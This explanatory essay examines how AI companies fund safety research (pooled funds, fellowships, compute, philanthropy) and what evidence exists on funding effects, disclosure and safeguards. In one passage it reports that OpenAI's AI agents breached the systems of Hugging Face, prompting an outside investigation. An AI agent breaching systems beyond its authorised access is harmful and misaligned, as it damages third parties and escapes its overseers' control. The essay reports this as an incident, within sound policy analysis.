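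The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, an industry body, and all four contributed to the fund, as did philanthropic backers such as the Packard Foundation. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. Four are universities (Caltech, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto), and most of the others are nonprofits or companies that specialise in AI research and testing.

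What the fund pays for and who runs it both affect its independence. For the first round in 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* said that results would be public, but limited grants to research on deployed models, which excluded systems that companies had built but not released. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over, so the companies' own association now manages the money. The Forum describes the selection in December as rigorous, but that is a weaker safeguard than an independent administrator.

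The companies that back the Alignment Project are further removed from its funding decisions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, created the project to fund research on making AI systems behave as people intend. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as British, Canadian and Australian public bodies and several philanthropies.

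OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the grant does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of already vetted projects that the fund can afford. If that is accurate, OpenAI had little chance to favour particular researchers. It could still influence the field's priorities by choosing to fund alignment rather than, say, research on regulation.

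Smaller grants can come with explicit protections too. In November 2026, OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network on AI and children. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* says that under the network's international charter, research teams control their own conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive findings. The promise to publish addresses the problem Oostrom found in drug trials, where results unfavourable to a sponsor's drug were more likely to go unpublished.

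Companies also support individual researchers. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) reports that major developers increasingly offer fellowships, residencies and academic partnerships. Anthropic's programme, for example, gives independent researchers money, mentoring and computing power, and its fellows typically make their research public. A fellow has a closer relationship with the company than the recipient of a pooled-fund grant does, because company staff may help shape the project as it develops.

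### Computing power and access to models

Some of the most valuable support is computing power and model access rather than money. The Alignment Project can offer cloud computing and credits for using commercial models, which it says allow experiments "beyond typical academic reach". OpenAI similarly says of its own work that some alignment research depends on access to frontier models and on computing power that independent researchers often lack.

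Access to models and computing can create more dependence than a cash grant of the same value. A researcher who loses a grant can apply elsewhere, but a project that studies one company's model may have no substitute if the company withdraws access. This support is also harder to trace. Gnewuch and colleagues acknowledge that their figures for industry funding omit it, and the public pages for the Alignment Project and Anthropic's fellowship don't list the total value of the computing these programs provide.

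### The Youth AI Safety Institute

A company can also help pay for an institute that tests its products. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, launched the Youth AI Safety Institute in May 2026 to test the AI products that children use. CNN reported that the institute started with an annual budget of $20 million, about twice the AI Safety Fund's total initial funding. The institute plans to do research and already works with a laboratory at Stanford's medical school, though it is not part of a university.

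When it announced the institute's launch, Common Sense Media (2026) listed Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest as "industry-related" funders, alongside investors and family foundations. On the institute's website, it acknowledges the conflict: "Some of our funders make AI products that we test." It says the institute alone is responsible for its standards, research and evaluations, and has complete editorial independence. Current employees and affiliates of funders cannot sit on the institute's advisory board, but the rule as announced would allow former ones.

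Common Sense Media has criticised these companies' products. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* reports that it rated ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude, Anthropic's model, "moderate risk". This is limited evidence of independence, because Common Sense Media was already assessing both companies' chatbots before it launched the institute. Ratings made after several years of funding would be a better test. A funder with no editorial control can also still withdraw its money, just as drug companies cancelled Winkle's contracts without needing to edit his papers.

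### Philanthropy tied to AI wealth

Some of the money for AI safety comes from philanthropies whose resources depend on AI companies, or from people who used to run such companies. Unlike the companies, these funders have no product of their own to defend, but they may still have reasons to prefer some kinds of research to others.

Common Sense Media classes the OpenAI Foundation as industry-related, although it operates as a grantmaking charity. Griffin (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation Pledges $1 Billion in Grants*, reports that the foundation promised to distribute $1 billion within a year, compared with $7.6 million in grants in 2024. The pledge also covers disease research, jobs and community programmes, so AI safety will get only part of it. According to the foundation's job advertisement, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, the safety programme will fund independent testing, industry standards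 and basic research. If a tenth of the pledge went to safety, that would be about ten times the AI Safety Fund's starting budget.

Individual donors can also matter. Abdalla and Abdalla cite a report in *The Intercept* that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, took advice on which academic AI ethicists his private foundation should support. A count of company grants would miss any money awarded this way.

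Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety work, is less directly connected to AI company money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock market listings. One of Coefficient Giving's grantees, the nonprofit Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant. OpenAI brought Redwood in to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations.

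Concern about donations from people whose wealth comes from AI shares is reasonable, but it is less clear which way the money would push research. These donors might prefer findings that don't threaten the industry. But donors who give to AI safety presumably already think AI is dangerous, and might prefer researchers who agree. Either preference could shape the field by affecting who gets funded, without anyone asking a researcher to change a result.

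Some grantees reply that having many funders protects them. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute, received commitments of over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Fund and others. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) says this diversity helps the institute stay independent while it works with AI companies. FAR.AI plans to use some of the money to develop ways of verifying those companies' safety claims. Having several funders does give an institute more freedom to offend one of them, provided that none supplies most of its budget. The announcement lists FAR.AI's main supporters but not the amount each gave.

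## Does company money change what AI research concludes, and what would guard against it?

No published study appears to have compared the conclusions of company-funded and independent research on AI safety, ethics or policy. Neither Abdalla and Abdalla's faculty audit nor the citation study by Gnewuch and colleagues covered conclusions. It is therefore unknown whether this field has a funding effect, and the closest evidence comes from other fields.

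The closest comparison of AI results by funder concerns medical software. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pooled studies of programs that look for broken bones in medical images. The programs caught 94 percent of fractures in four industry-funded studies and 89 percent in 11 others. They correctly cleared 86 percent of cases without a fracture in the funded studies and 90 percent in the others. The confidence intervals overlap on both measures, so neither group had a consistent advantage. The comparison is also a limited guide to policy research, which requires much more judgment than identifying fractures.

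### Which safety topics companies study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the work of five AI companies and six American universities, identifying 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025. Safety made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers (16 percent) than of the universities' (12 percent). The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release, while work on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (Hagendorff and Meding, 2020) also found that industry papers did not lag behind academic ones in considering social impact.

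Strauss and colleagues mainly complain that companies neglect harms that appear after release. In a keyword search, only 4 percent of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, but the universities' share was also only 6 percent.

The counts by topic don't suggest that companies simply avoid embarrassing subjects. After adjustment for shared authorship, the companies had 8 papers on misinformation and the universities had 53. Because the universities published more overall, the companies' rate was about a third of theirs. But the companies had 24 papers on hallucinations and other errors, which are well-known faults of their own products, and the universities had 28, so the companies' rate was about twice as high. The two rates were close on persuasion, sycophancy and similar problems.

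This study compares company employees with universities, and some of the university papers probably had company funding. It covers only the papers' topics, not their conclusions. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a concern with existential risk that draws attention to models and away from products. That concern could produce much the same pattern without any company funding.

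### Undisclosed ties in social media research

Researchers have studied industry ties more closely in social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for, collaborated with or received funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years. They found such ties for 49 percent of the articles, but only 20 percent of all the articles disclosed any. Of the 227 that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie.

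The definition of a tie is broad. The most common kind was collaboration, and writing a paper with a Microsoft researcher is a much weaker interest than depending on Microsoft for a salary. But public records miss a lot of funding. The researchers checked journal editors' CVs and found that the public data showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

Articles with industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, and scarce in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. One would expect this pattern if companies wanted to direct attention to users' behaviour and away from their products. But the study cannot show whether companies changed researchers' priorities or supported researchers whose priorities already suited them (industrial selection). It also did not test for bias in the findings within a topic, leaving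 that to future work.

In a 2025 article on tech research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who have received funding or fellowships from the company, but a database search found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledge Meta's support. The gap suggests under-reporting, but it can't be used to calculate how often it happens, because one grantee might publish five papers from a grant and another none.

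The second example is an experiment in which people stopped using Meta's platforms before the 2020 US election. Leaving was associated with a 2.6 percent reduction in votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. Because the study tested many outcomes, the researchers adjusted for the greater chance of a false positive. This raised the p-value to 0.076, and they judged the result not significant. Yet earlier Meta research had used a threshold of 0.05 for a benefit to voter turnout and 0.1 for benefits to well-being. The unadjusted election result would have met either threshold.

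Correcting for multiple tests is good practice, so the objection is to doing it inconsistently. The studies of benefits date from 2010 and 2012 and the election paper from 2024, so stricter statistical habits may explain some of the difference. A handful of studies chosen because they illustrate the problem can't show how often it happens. Both examples concern social media, and neither shows that AI companies' grants have changed what academics conclude about AI.

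### Which conclusions favour an AI company?

A drug company benefits when a trial favours its drug, but it is often unclear which conclusions an AI company would want from the research it funds. A paper warning that advanced AI could escape human control might lead to regulation that costs the company money. But it might also make the company's technology look extraordinarily powerful, or support rules that large companies can afford to follow and small rivals cannot. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay on industry funding in philosophy, suggests that companies may fund research on existential risk from AI partly because it makes their technology look powerful.

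A call for caution about regulation can also suit a company. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an influential paper that called for AI policy based on science and evidence. It argues that policymakers might have read that paper very differently if its authors' conflicts of interest had been clear. This is a fair argument for disclosure, but it doesn't show that those conflicts changed what the authors wrote.

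Companies' interests also differ. A finding that releasing model weights publicly is dangerous would hurt a company that releases them and help one that keeps its models closed. Researchers studying the funding effect would therefore have to judge each conclusion against its own funder's products and public positions. If they counted every warning as unfavourable to industry, they could miss a real effect or find one in the wrong direction.

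### Arguments that the concern is exaggerated

*Philosophy's Alignment Problem* argues that a few industry-funded enthusiasts can hardly skew AI ethics, because the vast majority of philosophers' work on AI is already negative, covering bias, surveillance, unemployment and other harms, and critical papers are easier to publish. The essay gives no count, and even a mostly negative literature wouldn't rule out a funding effect. If 90 percent of independent papers and 60 percent of funded ones were critical, most of the literature would be critical despite a large funding effect.

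The essay does identify a problem with the usual comparison between funded and independent papers, though. Independent researchers have their own incentives, including career rewards for finding faults in AI, so a difference in the papers' conclusions could come from bias in either group or both.

Another argument is that AI companies publish findings that make their own products look bad. In 2025, for example, Anthropic published a report on malicious uses of its model Claude. According to Strauss and colleagues, these included recruitment fraud, malware development and running networks of social media bots for political influence.

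This is good evidence that Anthropic doesn't suppress everything unfavourable. But drug companies also publish some unfavourable trials, and the published record still favours them if they publish good results more often. Nobody outside an AI company knows how many similar findings it has kept to itself. There is some evidence of suppression at Meta, where four employees gave Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children. Meta said any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. We can also learn little about the academics a company funds from what it publishes about its own models.

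Company ties also give researchers access and expertise that are hard to get elsewhere. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and ethics, lists research talent and data on how people use deployed systems among industry's main advantages. An academic who has never seen such data may reach a worse conclusion than one who has, regardless of who funds them.

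But the company decides what the access covers, so an agreement that gives researchers better data can also narrow what they can find. In a collaboration with the Center for Open Science, Meta agreed to give four selected laboratories data about teenagers' use of its platform, but barred them from requesting the specific content that the teenagers saw or shared. As Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, such a study cannot find harm from particular kinds of content, even if the academics are honest.

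### The missing study

A direct test would start with a specific question that both company-funded and independent researchers have studied, such as whether current safety tests predict how models behave after release. Researchers would collect all the papers on it, remove names, affiliations and acknowledgments, and give the text to at least two coders who did not know who had funded it. The researchers would have to decide in advance what counts as favourable to each funder. Someone else would identify the funding from acknowledgments, CVs and company announcements, counting computing power and model access as funding.

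There are precedents in health research. At the workshop recorded by the National Academies, Lisa Bero described an early study of whether reviews of second-hand smoke reached different conclusions depending on their sponsor. The study also looked at topic and year of publication. She warned that differences in effect size are harder to detect than differences in conclusions, because many other factors influence effect size. Coding conclusions is probably the better place to start in AI policy too, where many papers have no effect size.

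The study wouldn't need to be enormous if the effect were as large as in drug research. Suppose 85 percent of funded papers and 61 percent of independent ones reached favourable conclusions. About 51 papers in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. The simplest version of the calculation is

n = 7.85 × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.61 × 0.39) ÷ (0.85 − 0.61)² ≈ 50,

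where 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. Other standard versions give 51 to 53. Smaller effects need far more papers. To detect a gap between 71 and 61 percent, the study would need about 350 in each group. It would also need more if the same authors wrote several of the papers, because those papers are not independent pieces of evidence.

Finding 51 funded papers on one question could be difficult. If about a tenth of papers have industry funding, as at the big AI conferences, there would need to be roughly 500 papers on that question. A more realistic study would cover many questions and compare funded with independent papers on each one, much as Oostrom did with pairs of drugs.

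Even if company-funded papers were clearly more favourable to their funders than other papers, companies might be choosing academics who already agreed with them. To test whether the money changes conclusions, researchers could compare the same academics' conclusions before and after their first company grant. They could also track grant winners and applicants who narrowly missed out. If only the winners later became more favourable to the funder, that would be fairly strong evidence of influence.

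### Does disclosure work?

Disclosure in AI research has been much weaker than in medicine. Hagendorff and Meding searched 10,772 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences between 2015 and 2019 and found only three with an explicit conflict-of-interest statement. Yet between 15 and 20 percent of the purely academic papers named a company in their acknowledgments. The Tech Transparency Project's *From the Data* examined academic papers on policy questions important to Google. It reports that more than a quarter of the papers by directly funded authors did not disclose the funding.

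Some researchers now use stricter disclosure rules. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a checklist for disclosing free computing power and model access, past employment, shares, and relatives who work for companies with an interest in language models, whether or not the authors think these affected the research. More than 150 people have signed an open letter asking philosophy journals to require disclosure of industry ties.

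Krimsky calls disclosure necessary but not sufficient, because it only replaces "secrecy of bias" with "openness of bias". He imagines a judge who announces that he owns part of a private prison and then sentences someone to serve time there. The announcement doesn't make the sentence fairer. Krimsky would prohibit conflicts that compromise a scientist's autonomy, a university's independence or public trust in research.

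Prohibition can be hard to sustain in practice, however. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet* once refused to publish reviews or editorials by authors with relevant financial conflicts, but relaxed their rules because they had trouble finding qualified authors without such conflicts. AI journals might have the same trouble. In the 2026 social media study, authors with six or more articles in the leading journals almost always had an industry tie.

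Disclosure can only help if readers respond to it. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* (Leuz, Malani and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 17,000 articles in seven medical journals. Articles with disclosed conflicts had over two and a half times as many citations as the rest, perhaps because drug companies work with better-known researchers. To allow for this, the study looked at researchers who first disclosed a conflict after journals tightened their rules around 2001 and 2002. After the disclosure, citations to their earlier articles, which contained no such disclosure, fell by up to 7 percent relative to articles by similar authors.

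Medical researchers seem to discount work with conflicts of interest, at least a little. Leuz and colleagues argue that disclosure may have a larger effect on the article that contains it. But they also cite a study in emergency medicine in which disclosures had no effect on referees, who are best placed to demand changes.

People report a stronger reaction when asked directly. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, showed economists and members of the American public descriptions of research findings, then told them about a conflict of interest. Trust fell by 28 percent on average. The amount of money made surprisingly little difference; trust fell by 37 percent for a $10,000 consulting fee and 44 percent for $1 million. The papers were hypothetical, so the answers probably overstate how strongly readers react in practice.

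Neither study shows that readers discount industry-funded findings by the right amount. Someone reading a drug trial can look up how much industry funding tends to affect results in medicine. No such estimate exists for AI safety research, so readers could ignore a disclosure or dismiss a sound paper because of it.

### Registration, publication rights and independent funds

Registering studies in advance helps reduce selective publication, and Oostrom's estimate of the sponsorship effect is smaller for the period after medical journals began to require it. Registration would work reasonably well for experiments on AI models, but not for policy essays or philosophical arguments, which have no experimental results to withhold.

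Registration is also weaker when the company controls the data. Meta and its academic partners pre-registered their studies of the 2020 election, but one study disclosed about three dozen deviations from its plan. It later emerged that Meta had reduced harmful content on its platforms during the study period through 63 temporary measures. An AI company could test a model in private, see the results and only then invite academics to register a study. To prevent this, someone independent would need to see the company's earlier tests, or run the new ones without its help.

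A guaranteed right to publish guards against a company blocking findings it dislikes. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships with AI companies typically require company approval for publication. In a survey by Barrios and colleagues, readers' trust fell by 52 percent when a company that supplied data kept the right to review the results, and rose by 12 percent when it waived that right. A company with nothing to hide gives up little by agreeing to the guarantee, and outsiders can check whether it is in the contract. But it can't stop researchers from softening a conclusion in the hope of another grant, and it doesn't affect which questions get funded.

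Pooled and public funds can reduce both pressures if companies have no say in who receives grants. Such funds are the best available protection against industrial selection, although Holman and Bruner's model suggests that they must also avoid rewarding researchers for output that company money made possible. A company that contributes to a pooled fund can still influence the fund's broad subject and can stop contributing.

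Funding alone doesn't give researchers access to company data. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose that independent boards, free of competing interests, should decide who can use sensitive platform data. Strauss and colleagues similarly suggest giving verified academics limited samples of AI usage data, accredited auditors deeper access, and regulators legal powers. Companies would have to give up some control over research on their products, so they may not agree unless a law requires it.

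### Should the funding source count in judging a study?

Conrad and Becker have proposed criteria for judging a study's credibility that leave out who paid for it. These criteria are appealing because funding doesn't change whether an argument is valid, and people can easily use it as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. For example, Google complained about Oracle's support for the Campaign for Accountability, which runs the Tech Transparency Project, but that support doesn't show that the project's count of undisclosed funding is wrong. Anyone can check the count against the published database.

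Kevin Elliott's *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Criteria for Research Credibility* (2014) argues that criteria of this sort are likely to be ineffective or impractical in many cases. But Elliott does not think all research funded by interested parties deserves suspicion, because the risk of corruption is much more serious under some conditions than others.

Elliott has the better argument where readers cannot check the work themselves. A paper doesn't show which experiments its authors abandoned, and Cochrane's reviewers found that the usual quality checks could not explain the more favourable results of sponsored drug studies. The problem is milder in philosophy, where a reader can test the argument on the page but may not notice that the author has left out a serious objection.

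How much a paper's funding should matter to readers depends on what else they can see about the study. They have little reason for extra doubt about a company-funded paper's results if the data are public, the tests are reproducible and the researchers had a contractual right to publish. If the company chose the researchers, controlled access to the model and could veto publication, it would be reasonable to wait for independent confirmation before relying on a favourable result.
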